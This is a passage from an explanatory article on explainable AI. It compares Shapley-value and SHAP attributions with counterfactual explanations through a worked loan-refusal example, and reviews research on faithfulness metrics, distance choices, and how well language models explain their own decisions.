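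*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a proof, checked in the language Lean, that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Equally good models may rely on different features from a correlated pair. If the lender retrains and the new model relies on the other feature, a faithful ranking has to change, even if the decisions hardly change.

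### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

If people can't recognize a good attribution by looking at it, they can use a test that scores attributions against the model. These tests can also disagree with each other, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness did in the example of the lender that gave points for having a guarantor.

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares three of them on five tabular datasets. The candidates were attributions from Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, each with four baselines, plus a set of random numbers. The three tests were:

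- Prediction gap on important features (PGI), which alters the features with the highest attributions and measures how far the output moves.
- Ablation, which alters features in order of importance and measures how fast the model's performance falls.
- Bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the shapes of the others.

One experiment used sets of explanations whose order from best to worst was known in advance. The researchers took the correct attributions for a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them among the cases, so that more cases had an explanation belonging to another case. As the explanations deteriorated, only the ablation score got steadily worse, and PGI sometimes improved.

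PGI also depends heavily on its settings. On a dataset of spam emails, one baseline for Integrated Gradients scored best when the test altered up to 11 features, another when it altered 12 to 41, and a third when it altered more. With one type of noise, the random numbers scored better than a genuine attribution.

In the loan example, which explanation PGI rates higher depends on how much it alters the top feature. The gradient ranks savings first, and the Shapley values rank years in the job first. If PGI alters the top feature by one unit, savings move the score by 3 points and years by 1, so the gradient rates higher. If it alters each feature by a typical amount, say £10,000 for savings and four years for time in the job, savings still move the score by 3 points but years move it by 4, so the Shapley values rate higher.

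*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports "little consensus" overall, which is a bit too pessimistic about the top of the rankings. PGI and ablation ranked the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on all five datasets. Bottleneck distance was the exception, and its definition doesn't involve faithfulness. It gives the best score to the explanation most similar to the rest, so if most candidates are poor, the top-ranked one will probably be poor too.

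*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites the LATEC benchmark, which covers 17 methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations, as evidence that conflicting metrics make rankings unreliable. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work in which one metric's highest-ranked method was often another's lowest.

Written explanations are also hard to test. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two faithfulness tests to explanations that language models wrote for their answers to common-sense questions. The tests gave opposite results in 48% of cases, averaged over four fairly small or old models.

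Many tests feed the model unrealistic inputs, which can make the resulting attributions wrong. For example, Watson notes that shuffling a pregnancy feature produces records of pregnant men. A model that has never seen such a case may give erratic outputs, which the test will then treat as evidence that pregnancy matters. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of 13 attribution methods on models that read documents, tries to reduce this problem by choosing the replacement values that disturb each model least.

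A test can also favour a method that shares its assumptions. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that LIME's explanations are optimal by construction on one measure of local infidelity. A good score on that measure shows that LIME met its objective, but not whether the objective was the right one.

It is possible to test the tests. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

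$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ ranks $u$ as more faithful. Since nobody knows the true order for real explanations, the experiments used random explanations as the unfaithful ones. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two criteria that conflicted in the guarantor example, did best. Both can be good at rejecting random explanations and still disagree about two plausible ones, which is the choice a user faces.

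*XAI-Units* (2025) points out that, without known correct attributions, metrics usually show only how methods compare with one another, and all of the methods may be poor.

Shanklin and colleagues think that much of this disagreement is unavoidable, because an attribution does not come with a definite claim. We can read the same list of numbers as a prediction of how the score will change, as a ranking of features or as a selection of the few that matter, and each reading calls for a different test. They advise first deciding which claim the explanation is meant to convey in a given setting, and then choosing the test. Some claims are very simple to test. If our applicant wants to know whether another £10,000 of savings would have secured the loan, the lender can run the model on (4, 2, 6) and look at the decision.

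## The different questions that attributions and counterfactuals answer

Our applicant wants to know about the decision, but the Shapley values (−2, 0, +4) describe the score. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that explaining a decision is a different task from explaining a model's prediction. A decision may not follow directly from one prediction. For example, if the interest rate is high enough, a lender may approve someone who is fairly likely to default, and some systems combine the predictions of several models before acting.

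### Removing the evidence for a decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues extend the method that Martens and Provost developed for documents, which looks for words to remove. For other kinds of data, "removing" a feature means setting it to a value chosen in advance, such as the average. Let $C$ be the decision system, $c$ its decision about the case $I$, and $I'(E)$ the same case after we remove the features in a set $E$. Then $E$ is a counterfactual explanation if

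$$C(I'(E)) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad C(I'(E')) = c \;\text{ for every } E' \subsetneq E$$

Removing the whole set of features must change the decision, and removing only part of it must not. The second condition keeps out unnecessary features.

Three short examples compare these explanations with Shapley values. Each has three features, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, which all equal 1 in the case at hand and become 0 when removed. The system acts if the score is at least 1. In the first example the score is

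$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

which comes to 22. The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so $A_3$ ranks first, but it has no effect on the decision. It adds points only if $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those reaches the threshold without it.

An obvious remedy is to calculate Shapley values for the decision itself, counting 1 if the system acts and 0 if it does not. This gives ½, ½ and 0, which correctly leaves $A_3$ with nothing. The trouble is that three quite different systems get the same values:

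| The system acts if | Shapley values of the decision | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present | ½, ½, 0 | $A_1$ and $A_2$ together |
| $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both present | ½, ½, 0 | $A_1$ alone; $A_2$ alone |
| Only $A_1$ is present, only $A_2$ is present, or all three are | ½, ½, 0 | $A_1$ alone; $A_2$ alone; $A_3$ alone |

In the last system, $A_3$ has a Shapley value of 0, even though removing it reverses the decision. Adding $A_3$ turns inaction into action in two of the six possible orders and action into inaction in two others, so the effects cancel.

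Few organisations would adopt the last rule. The contrast between the first two is more troubling, because "either is enough" and "both are required" are ordinary rules, and someone who wants a different decision needs to know which one applies.

### Three case studies

The same thing happened with real data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used 71,938 loans from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club to simulate a system that refused anyone whose estimated probability of default was above 23%. SHAP, applied to the decision, ranked the loan amount first for all four refused applicants they examined closely. But one of these applicants had six counterfactual explanations and another had 15, and the two shared only one, that the loan amount was too large.

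One example uses only an applicant's loan amount and annual income. Setting either to its average would have secured the loan, and SHAP gave each a weight of ½. Lowering the threshold by 2.5 percentage points made the lender stricter, so both features had to change, but SHAP still gave each a weight of ½.

A counterfactual explanation of this kind also depends heavily on the replacement value, just as a Shapley value depends on its baseline. One applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower, and when the average was the replacement, this alone explained the refusal. When the replacement was instead the amount that a model predicted for approved applicants with similar characteristics, the excess shrank to $123. The loan amount then dropped out of the explanation, leaving only an income $32,568 lower than predicted.

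The second case study used Facebook data on 587,745 people and 10,822 pages they could "Like". A simulated advertiser targeted the 1% of users most likely to be over 50, including one who was 34. For this user, five runs of SHAP produced five different lists of the three most important pages, and only Paul McCartney's page was in all of them. A search for counterfactuals took a tenth of a second and found that removing any one of several Likes, including those for Paul McCartney and Elvis Presley, would have stopped the user from being targeted.

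This is mostly evidence of sampling error in SHAP, since the top three became stable with eight times as many samples. The counterfactuals were also unusually easy to find. The model gave this user a 42% probability of being over 50, and the cut-off was 41.1%, so removing almost any Like typical of older people would have changed the prediction.

In the third study, a charity chose which households to write to by multiplying two predictions, the probability of a donation and its likely size. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of donation size, but it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to write. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP, because the SHAP values explained each model separately, while the decision depended on the product of the two predictions. Still, it shows that an explanation of one model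 may reveal little about a system that contains it.

### Why the average applicant does not explain the refusal

Years in the job has the largest Shapley value in our loan example but counts towards approval. We might hope to find the real reason for the refusal by removing evidence, with the average applicant (5, 1, 2) supplying the replacement values:

| Features set to the average | Score | Decision |
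|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | Refuse |
| Income | 19 | Refuse |
| Savings | 17 | Refuse |
| Years in job | 13 | Refuse |
| Income and savings | 19 | Refuse |
| Income and years | 15 | Refuse |
| Savings and years | 13 | Refuse |
| All three | 15 | Refuse |

No combination changes the decision, so no explanation of this kind exists, and the Shapley values for the decision against the same baseline are all zero. The two families agree here once they explain the same thing relative to the same baseline. Compared with the average applicant, nothing about this person caused the refusal, because the lender would refuse the average applicant too.

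Fernández-Loría and colleagues anticipate this. Many systems have a default decision, which they make unless the evidence favours another. Explaining a default usually means saying there was not enough evidence to depart from it, so they concentrate on decisions that are not defaults. If our applicant had been in the job for ten years, the score would have been 21 and the lender would have approved the loan. Replacing ten years with the average of two would lower the score to 13, so years in the job would explain the approval.

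A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have been enough, and answering that means the replacement values can't be fixed at the average. In the opening section's counterfactuals, the applicant would have been approved with an income of 5.5, savings of 2 or nine years in the job, all of which are better than average. The counterfactual on years is compatible with the Shapley value of +4, because the applicant's six years in the job helped, but not enough for approval.

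### Necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the difference between the families in terms of necessity and sufficiency. They borrow from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which is about the causes of a particular event. Their example is a model that gives a positive result if

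$$0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c \geq 0.5$$

and a case in which all three inputs equal 1, for a total of 0.6.

If $a$ becomes 0, the total falls to 0.2 and the result is negative, so $a = 1$ was necessary. If only $b$ becomes 0, the total is exactly 0.5 and the result is still positive, so $b$ was not necessary on its own, and neither was $c$. Halpern's broader definition still counts $b$ as a cause, because $b$ would have been decisive if $c$ had been 0.

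A set of inputs is sufficient if keeping their values fixed guarantees the result whatever the other inputs are. No single input is sufficient here, since even with $a = 1$ the total can be as low as 0.4. But $a$ and $b$ together guarantee a total of at least 0.5, as do $a$ and $c$.

Few real models have features that are completely necessary or sufficient, so Mothilal and colleagues define degrees of each. The degree of necessity that goes with counterfactuals is the share of relevant cases in which changing the feature alone reverses the result:

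$$\alpha_{CF} = \Pr\big( x_j \leftarrow a' \text{ changes the result} \;\big|\; x_j = a,\; y = y^* \big)$$

The degree of sufficiency is the share of cases that have the result $y^*$ when we set the feature to its actual value:

$$\beta = \Pr\big( y = y^* \;\big|\; x_j \leftarrow a \big)$$

In these formulas, $x_j$ is the feature, $a$ is its actual value and $a'$ is some other value. If all eight combinations of 0s and 1s in the example are equally likely, the input $a$ has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of ¾, while the inputs $b$ and $c$ each have ½ on both measures.

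According to Mothilal and colleagues, counterfactual methods reflect whether a feature value is necessary for a result, while LIME and SHAP reflect whether it is sufficient. The claim about counterfactuals is convincing, since a counterfactual that changes one feature shows that the result depended on that feature's value, with everything else held fixed. The claim about LIME and SHAP is only roughly right, because they compare having a feature value with not having it and so do not measure sufficiency alone. For example, if a lender approved everyone, any income would be sufficient for approval, but its Shapley value would be zero.

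*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) scores an explanation of a time-series prediction by the probability that the selected stretches of data preserve the prediction on their own and that removing them changes it.

### How far the rankings differed

Mothilal and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on 200 cases from each of three datasets about income or credit. To measure necessity, they let a counterfactual search change only one highly ranked feature and recorded how often it succeeded. On German Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. A search that could change any of the other 17 features succeeded almost every time, which is partly expected because it could change many features instead of one.

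To measure sufficiency, they held a top feature fixed and let the search change every other feature. On German Credit and the income data, the search nearly always found a counterfactual, which put sufficiency close to zero. But this test is much stricter than the definition of $\beta$. In the three-input example, keeping $a$ at 1 preserves the result in three of the four combinations of the other two inputs. A search for one counterfactual would find the fourth, and $a$ would get a sufficiency of zero.

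They also used counterfactuals to rank features, by generating several counterfactuals for each case and counting how often each feature changed. They generated them with two methods, the search proposed by Wachter and colleagues and DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which looks for counterfactuals that differ from one another.

On German Credit, DiCE's importance scores correlated below 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP, and the correlation sometimes became negative as the number of counterfactuals grew. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two in 98% of cases. On Lending Club data, the attribution and counterfactual methods agreed well because one feature, the company's grade for each loan, dominated the model.

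The methods differed most on a model with 222 features that predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. DiCE gave the most importance to triage measurements, LIME to patients' complaints and SHAP to demographic details. Someone checking the model for unfair treatment could reach opposite conclusions depending on which method they used. LIME and SHAP, which are both attribution methods, also had almost no correlation with each other, so the difference between attributions and counterfactuals cannot be the whole cause of the disagreement.

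Ranking features by how often counterfactuals change them is crude, and it adds some disagreement. A method that generates diverse counterfactuals will spread its changes over many features, including ones that LIME or SHAP would rank low.

### Attempts to join the two

If much of the gap comes from the baseline, one solution is to use counterfactuals as the baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that does this, called Counterfactual SHAP. It calculates Shapley values against a set of counterfactuals for the case being explained, and adds an arrow to each feature to show whether the feature's value is above or below the average of that set.

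In the loan example, we can use the three counterfactuals (5.5, 1, 6), (4, 2, 6) and (4, 1, 9) as the baseline. They average (4.5, 1.33, 7), so the attributions are 2 × (4 − 4.5) = −1 for income, 3 × (1 − 1.33) = −1 for savings and 1 × (6 − 7) = −1 for years. Together they account for the three missing points, and moving towards the baseline now means increasing every feature. The attribution for years in the job changes from +4 to −1 because the applicant's six years are above the average for all applicants but below the average for these approved ones.

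To test the method, Albini and colleagues assumed that a person would change the few features that counted most against them, each in the direction indicated for that feature. They then measured how far the person would have to move before the decision changed. Counterfactual SHAP did better than SHAP with ordinary baselines on all three datasets. Part of the advantage may come from the directions, which Counterfactual SHAP computes separately for each case, while the other methods had to use one direction per feature for everyone.

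A year later, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that the two families can coincide exactly. They made two changes:

- On the attribution side, they calculated Counterfactual SHAP for the decision instead of the score.
- On the counterfactual side, they gave each counterfactual one unit of credit and divided it equally among the features it changes.

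The results are identical if every counterfactual is as sparse as possible, so that putting back any of the changed features restores the original decision. The second condition in the definition by Fernández-Loría and colleagues requires the same thing.

The three-input rule shows why sparsity matters. A counterfactual that sets $a$, $b$ and $c$ all to 0 changes more than it needs to. Equal division then gives each input ⅓ of the credit, while the Shapley calculation gives $a$ ⅔ and the others ⅙ each. The two methods agree on sparser counterfactuals, giving $a$ all the credit if only $a$ changes, and $b$ and $c$ ½ each if only those two change. In experiments on three datasets, making the counterfactuals sparse changed the explanations considerably, with rank correlations between the original and sparse versions ranging from 0.03 to 0.84.

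Attributions can also help to produce sparse counterfactuals. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2026) uses a Shapley-based attribution to decide which of a counterfactual's changes to keep. Across four datasets and twelve models, the method achieved the same effect with 26–45% of the original changes.

### Five types of counterfactual

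So far "counterfactual explanation" has meant either a set of features to remove or a set of new values to adopt. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine properties that one might want from a method that produces counterfactuals, and prove that no method can have them all. One impossible combination consists of three requirements that each sound reasonable:

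- Success: every case gets at least one explanation.
- Novelty: the explanation contains only values that the case does not already have.
- Strong validity: every case with the values in the explanation gets a different decision.

They cannot all hold because for some models and cases no set of new values carries such a guarantee. Other combinations fail for simpler reasons. For example, one property requires an explanation to use only the case's own values, and another requires that inserting the explanation into the case changes the decision, but inserting values that are already there changes nothing. The theorem is best understood as a way of sorting explanations into five types. The table applies these types to our loan, assuming that no feature can be negative.

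| Type | What it identifies | Example for the loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values shared by every case with this decision | None |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Values of this case such that any change to all of them changes the decision | None |
| Global sufficient reason | Values that guarantee a different decision for anyone | Income of £85,000 with savings of £10,000 |
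| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same guarantee, using only values the applicant does not have | Income of £100,000 |
| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that change the decision if the rest of this case stays the same | Income of £55,000 |

An income of £100,000 earns 20 points, so anyone who has it gets the loan. An income of £55,000 earns 11 points and is enough only because this applicant gets nine more from savings and years in the job. There are no necessary reasons, because the applicant's values could also get worse, and the lender would still refuse.

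Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons, which have the advantage that at least one always exists. They think necessary reasons, when available, suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. The types are easy to confuse. "You would have got the loan if your income had not been £40,000" sounds like a necessary reason but is false for an income of £30,000. "With an income of £55,000 you would have got the loan" is true, but a friend with that income and no savings might wrongly take it as a guarantee.

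### When the two families contradict each other

Most disagreements between an attribution and a counterfactual are not contradictions. For instance, the Shapley value of 0 for savings and the counterfactual on savings are both true because they involve different comparisons.

An explanation is easier to test against a counterfactual if it identifies features sufficient for the decision. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) study "why" explanations, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee the decision if their values stay fixed, and "why not" explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can change the decision if their values change. They prove that each "why" explanation is a minimal set containing at least one feature from every "why not" explanation, and vice versa.

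For the three-input rule, the "why" explanations are {$a$, $b$} and {$a$, $c$}, and the "why not" explanations are {$a$} and {$b$, $c$}. Each complete list can be worked out from the other. For example, the counterfactual that changes only $a$ disproves the claim that $b$ and $c$ are sufficient for the positive result.

In the loan example, changing income, savings or years in the job alone can reverse the refusal. A "why" explanation must therefore include all three. Fixing only two of the applicant's values does not guarantee a refusal, because the third could be high enough for the loan to be approved.

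A numerical attribution can also contradict a counterfactual if it uses that counterfactual as its baseline. Suppose the lender tells our applicant that savings of £20,000 would have secured the loan. It also sends Shapley values for the score that add up to −1, with the counterfactual (4, 2, 6) as the baseline. Shapley values must add up to the applicant's score minus the baseline's score, so these imply that the counterfactual scores 18, which is a refusal and contradicts what the lender said. Running the model on (4, 2, 6) gives 20, so the Shapley values are wrong and should have been (0, −3, 0).

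## The argument that a counterfactual explanation cannot be wrong

In the last example, one run of the model showed that the lender's counterfactual was right and its Shapley values were wrong. Some researchers argue more generally that a counterfactual explanation is always correct, because making the suggested changes leads to a different decision by definition. On this view, two counterfactuals for the same refusal can both be correct even if they have nothing in common, though one may be less useful than the other.

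Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone who gives a counterfactual explanation asserts only that this model, given these changed inputs, returns a different decision.
2. They give the explanation only after the model has returned that decision.
3. The model is fixed and deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same decision.
4. Assertions of this kind about different inputs cannot contradict one another.

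### The cost of checking

The argument's main appeal is that a counterfactual is easy to check. An auditor can find out whether savings of £20,000 would have secured our applicant's loan by running the model once, on (4, 2, 6). This test is certain to reveal a false claim, which is more than Watson's standard for testing explanations requires.

An exact Shapley value is an average over up to $2^p$ subsets of features, where $p$ is the number of features. Our lender's model has three features, so there are eight subsets. With 20 features there are 1,048,576, and each needs an expected score. If the auditor estimates each score by averaging over 100 past applicants, the check takes about 105 million model runs. The auditor also needs the lender's data, whereas checking the counterfactual requires only access to the model.

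Some models, including linear ones, allow shortcuts. An auditor can also check that the attributions add up to the right total, but this catches only some errors. For our applicant, the incorrect values (−1, 0, +3) have the same total as the correct ones, (−2, 0, +4).

A refused applicant usually can't run the lender's model even once, so they have to trust the lender or an auditor whichever kind of explanation they receive.

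### "Closest" depends on how one measures distance

People who give counterfactual explanations usually claim that the change is the smallest one that would alter the model's decision, not only that it would alter it. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the "closest possible world" with the other outcome, and Amgoud and Cooper find that most existing methods look for the closest input, differing mainly in how they define closeness.

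In the loan example, the answer depends on the definition. Suppose the typical spread among applicants is £20,000 for income, £10,000 for savings and five years for time in the job. The table shows the size of each change, measured in three ways.

| Change that secures the loan | Money in tens of thousands | Money in thousands | Divided by typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 more income | 1.5 | 15 | 0.75 |
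| £10,000 more savings | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Three more years in the job | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

When money is measured in tens of thousands of pounds, the change in savings is the smallest. If it is measured in thousands instead, the change in years is the smallest, even though the applicant and the model are the same. Dividing each change by the feature's typical spread removes this dependence on units, and the change in years is still the smallest, while the change in savings is the largest. All three counterfactuals are valid under every measure, but the claim that "the smallest change is £10,000 more in savings" is true only for the first column.

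Dividing by the spread does not settle which counterfactual is closer, because the spread depends on whose data the lender uses. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call such scaling "somewhat arbitrary" from the point of view of the person who must act on the explanation. They imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of annual income equivalent to a year in the job, and a competitor whose data make it $10,000. With the same figures in pounds, our applicant's £15,000 rise would count as three years for the first lender, so income and years would tie, but as a year and a half for the second, so income would be closer.

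Barocas and colleagues say it is better to measure a change by how much money, effort or time it would take the applicant. This varies from person to person, and the lender seldom knows it. Someone who likes their job and is in no hurry for the loan can easily wait three years, but waiting that long is useless to someone who needs the money this month.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the network that predicts law students' grades. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction, and tried three distance functions. Here are the results for two students whose predictions were above average:

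| Distance function | First student (grade average 3.1, test score 39.0) | Second student (grade average 3.7, test score 48.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unscaled | 1.5 and 38.4 | −1.6 and 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 3.0 and 34.0 | 3.5 and 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.1 and 34.0 | 3.7 and 32.4 |

The unscaled distance favours large changes to the grade average, because grades cover a much narrower range than test scores. The resulting counterfactual for the second student has a negative grade average, which is impossible. The network still calculates a prediction for that input, so the counterfactual can be true of the network even though no student could have that average.

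Even when everyone agrees on a distance measure, it can be hard to show that no closer counterfactual exists. The search that Wachter and colleagues use can get stuck at a solution that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall. Starting the search from several random points helps, but it doesn't guarantee finding the closest counterfactual.

Complexity theory explains why this is difficult. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) examines how hard it is to decide whether changing at most $k$ features can alter a model's decision. A computer can solve this problem quickly for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold as our lender does. For a neural network with several layers, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual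 Explanations in XAI* (2026) explains that whenever the answer to an NP problem is "yes", there is an efficient way to prove it. A valid counterfactual that changes at most $k$ features is such a proof, and anyone can check it with one query. No comparably short proof is known for "no", the answer needed to show that a counterfactual is the smallest.

For example, suppose a model has 30 yes-or-no features and a counterfactual changes five of them. One query confirms that these changes alter the model's output. Confirming by trial that no combination of four or fewer changes would also do so takes 31,930 queries. A counterfactual is therefore easy to verify only if it isn't also claimed to be the closest.

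### Counterfactuals that nobody checked

The argument also assumes that someone has run the model on the changed inputs. A search runs the model repeatedly, but it can still return an input whose score falls just short of the threshold.

The search objective from the opening section is an example. It adds a penalty for missing the target, weighted by $\lambda$, to the distance from the real applicant. If each feature has a median absolute deviation of 1, the search raises only our applicant's savings, by an amount $t$, and minimises

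$$\lambda (17 + 3t - 20)^2 + t$$

The minimum is at $t = 1 - 1/(18\lambda)$, where the score is $20 - 1/(6\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the search returns savings of £19,444, with a score of 19.83. With $\lambda = 10$, it returns £19,944, with a score of 19.98. The lender refuses the loan in both cases, and would for any finite $\lambda$, because the search always trades a little of the score for a shorter distance.

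Stopping when the score is "close enough" to 20 is therefore inadequate for a decision with a sharp threshold. The lender can instead aim slightly above 20, or round up to £20,000, and then run the model on the result.

Language models create a more serious version of the problem, because they can write a counterfactual explanation of their own decision without anyone running them on the changed input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested how often such explanations are true. They built three small datasets that contain every possible combination of a few features:

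- 1,920 people described by age and education, where the model predicted whether they earned more than $50,000.
- 1,600 houses described by area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, where it predicted whether the price was above $1.5 million.
- 1,936 patients described by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, where it predicted heart disease.

Seven language models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, first made a prediction for every case. Each model then had to revise each case to reverse its own prediction. Because the datasets were complete, the researchers could look up the model's prediction for the revised case. They could also find the closest case with the opposite prediction, which is rarely possible with real data.

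They asked the models for any revision that would change the prediction and, separately, for the smallest such revision. The table shows averages over the seven models. "Overshoot" is how much further a valid counterfactual was from the original input than necessary, as a share of the greatest possible distance in the dataset.

| Dataset | Valid, any revision | Overshoot, any revision | Valid, smallest revision | Overshoot, smallest revision |
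|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 13% | 36% | 2% |
| House prices | 96% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 36% | 27% | 2% |

When the models could make any revision, they were nearly always right, but often by making huge changes. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Most of the models' counterfactuals were false when they had to make the smallest revision, and they found an exact smallest counterfactual only 15% of the time on average.

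The failures do not seem to come from misunderstanding distance. The three models trained to reason at length picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time, yet they did no better overall at explaining their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from one of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and found that it never explicitly tried to predict its own answer and wrote about the decision boundary as though it belonged to another model. Telling it to predict its own behaviour step by step raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

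These models are now old, and later results are more encouraging, though not directly comparable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, could edit film reviews and short passages so that their own classification would change. The share of valid counterfactuals ranged from 3% for the smallest model to over 96%, depending on the model, the task and the prompt. It rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

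Part of the difference from the earlier study probably comes from the tasks. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is an obvious way to make a review positive, but it's much less obvious how many square feet a house needs to cross a price threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues also could not measure how close the edits were to the smallest possible edits, because nobody can list every possible review.

One of their prompts made the model name the important words before editing them. This usually produced smaller edits that matched human judgements better, but it did not consistently make the counterfactuals more valid. A reader therefore can't tell which counterfactuals are valid by how sensible they look.

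Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested ordinary written explanations by whether they helped other models predict the explaining model's answers to similar questions. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

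If predictions are 80% accurate without the explanation and 86% accurate with it, the gain is 6/20, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain was 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

In one case, researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The stated principle therefore implied a false counterfactual, that the model would make the same choice if the sexes were reversed.

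Training may reduce such errors. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain which parts of an input influenced them, using the models' actual behaviour on modified inputs as the correct answers. Even when these answers came from an earlier version of the model, the explanations often matched the current version's behaviour better than the earlier one's.

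None of this counts against counterfactuals that someone has checked, and checking one from a language model also takes little compute. A lender could run the model on each proposed counterfactual and discard the false ones. Going by the 2025 results for smallest revisions, the lender would then have no counterfactual to give most applicants, but the ones it did give would be true.

### Models that change or answer at random

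Lenders retrain their models when the economy changes or borrowers start behaving differently. Barocas and colleagues point out that the explanations themselves may change how borrowers behave.

If our lender raised its threshold from 20 to 20.5, all three counterfactuals from the opening section would no longer lead to approval, because each gives a score of exactly 20. "You would have got the loan with savings of £20,000" would still be true of the old model, but an applicant who saved the money and applied again would be refused again. The counterfactual on years is especially vulnerable to such a change because it takes three years to act on.

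The smallest counterfactuals are the most fragile because they leave no margin above the threshold. Savings of £25,000 would give a score of 21.5, which would be enough for any threshold up to 21.5, but that is more than the smallest change needed. A lender therefore has to choose between a counterfactual that is as close as possible and one that is likely to remain valid.

Wachter and colleagues proposed a legal solution, which Barocas and colleagues describe as treating the counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended changes, the lender must grant the loan even if its model has changed. This would make the advice reliable, but only because the lender had committed itself, since the new model might still return a refusal.

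Randomness causes a different difficulty, because language models often sample their answers and can reach different decisions on the same input. If a lender's model would approve our applicant in 40% of runs, it could refuse the application on one run and approve it unchanged on the next. Changing nothing would then count as a valid counterfactual. The lender would have to give probabilities instead, for instance by saying that another £10,000 of savings raises the chance of approval from 40% to 95%.

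One query can no longer verify such a claim. If a changed input leads to approval half the time, a single run will confirm the claim half the time, and five runs will all end in approval about 3% of the time. The lender has to estimate the probability from a sample, which brings back the sampling error that affects estimated Shapley values.

In practice, this may matter only near the decision boundary. Mayne and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on 50 rewordings of the income question and sampled its answers. Its predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91% of its false counterfactuals were false under all 50 wordings, so randomness doesn't explain most of its errors. But the smallest valid counterfactuals lie next to the boundary, where the predictions were least stable.

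### Whether counterfactuals can contradict one another

If every counterfactual explanation is true, no two of them contradict each other, so the fourth premise matters only to someone who hasn't checked them. An applicant who knows nothing about the model might receive two very different counterfactuals. A model can return any combination of decisions for two different inputs, so the applicant cannot infer from the difference that either counterfactual is false.

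Two counterfactual explanations can contradict each other when the applicant knows something about the model. Suppose the lender has said that its score is linear, and it refuses a loan to an applicant with £10,000 in savings. According to one explanation, the applicant would have got the loan with savings of £20,000. According to another, the applicant would have got it with no savings. With everything else fixed, a linear score that reaches the threshold at both £0 and £20,000 must also reach it at £10,000. At least one of the explanations must therefore be false, and the applicant can work this out without running the model.

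Claims about closeness can also conflict. "The smallest change is to savings" and "the smallest change is to years in the job" contradict each other if they use the same distance measure, but both may be true if they use different ones. Similarly, if a lender reports Shapley values without the baseline, two different sets of values may contradict each other, or both may be correct for different baselines.

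### The same argument for Shapley values

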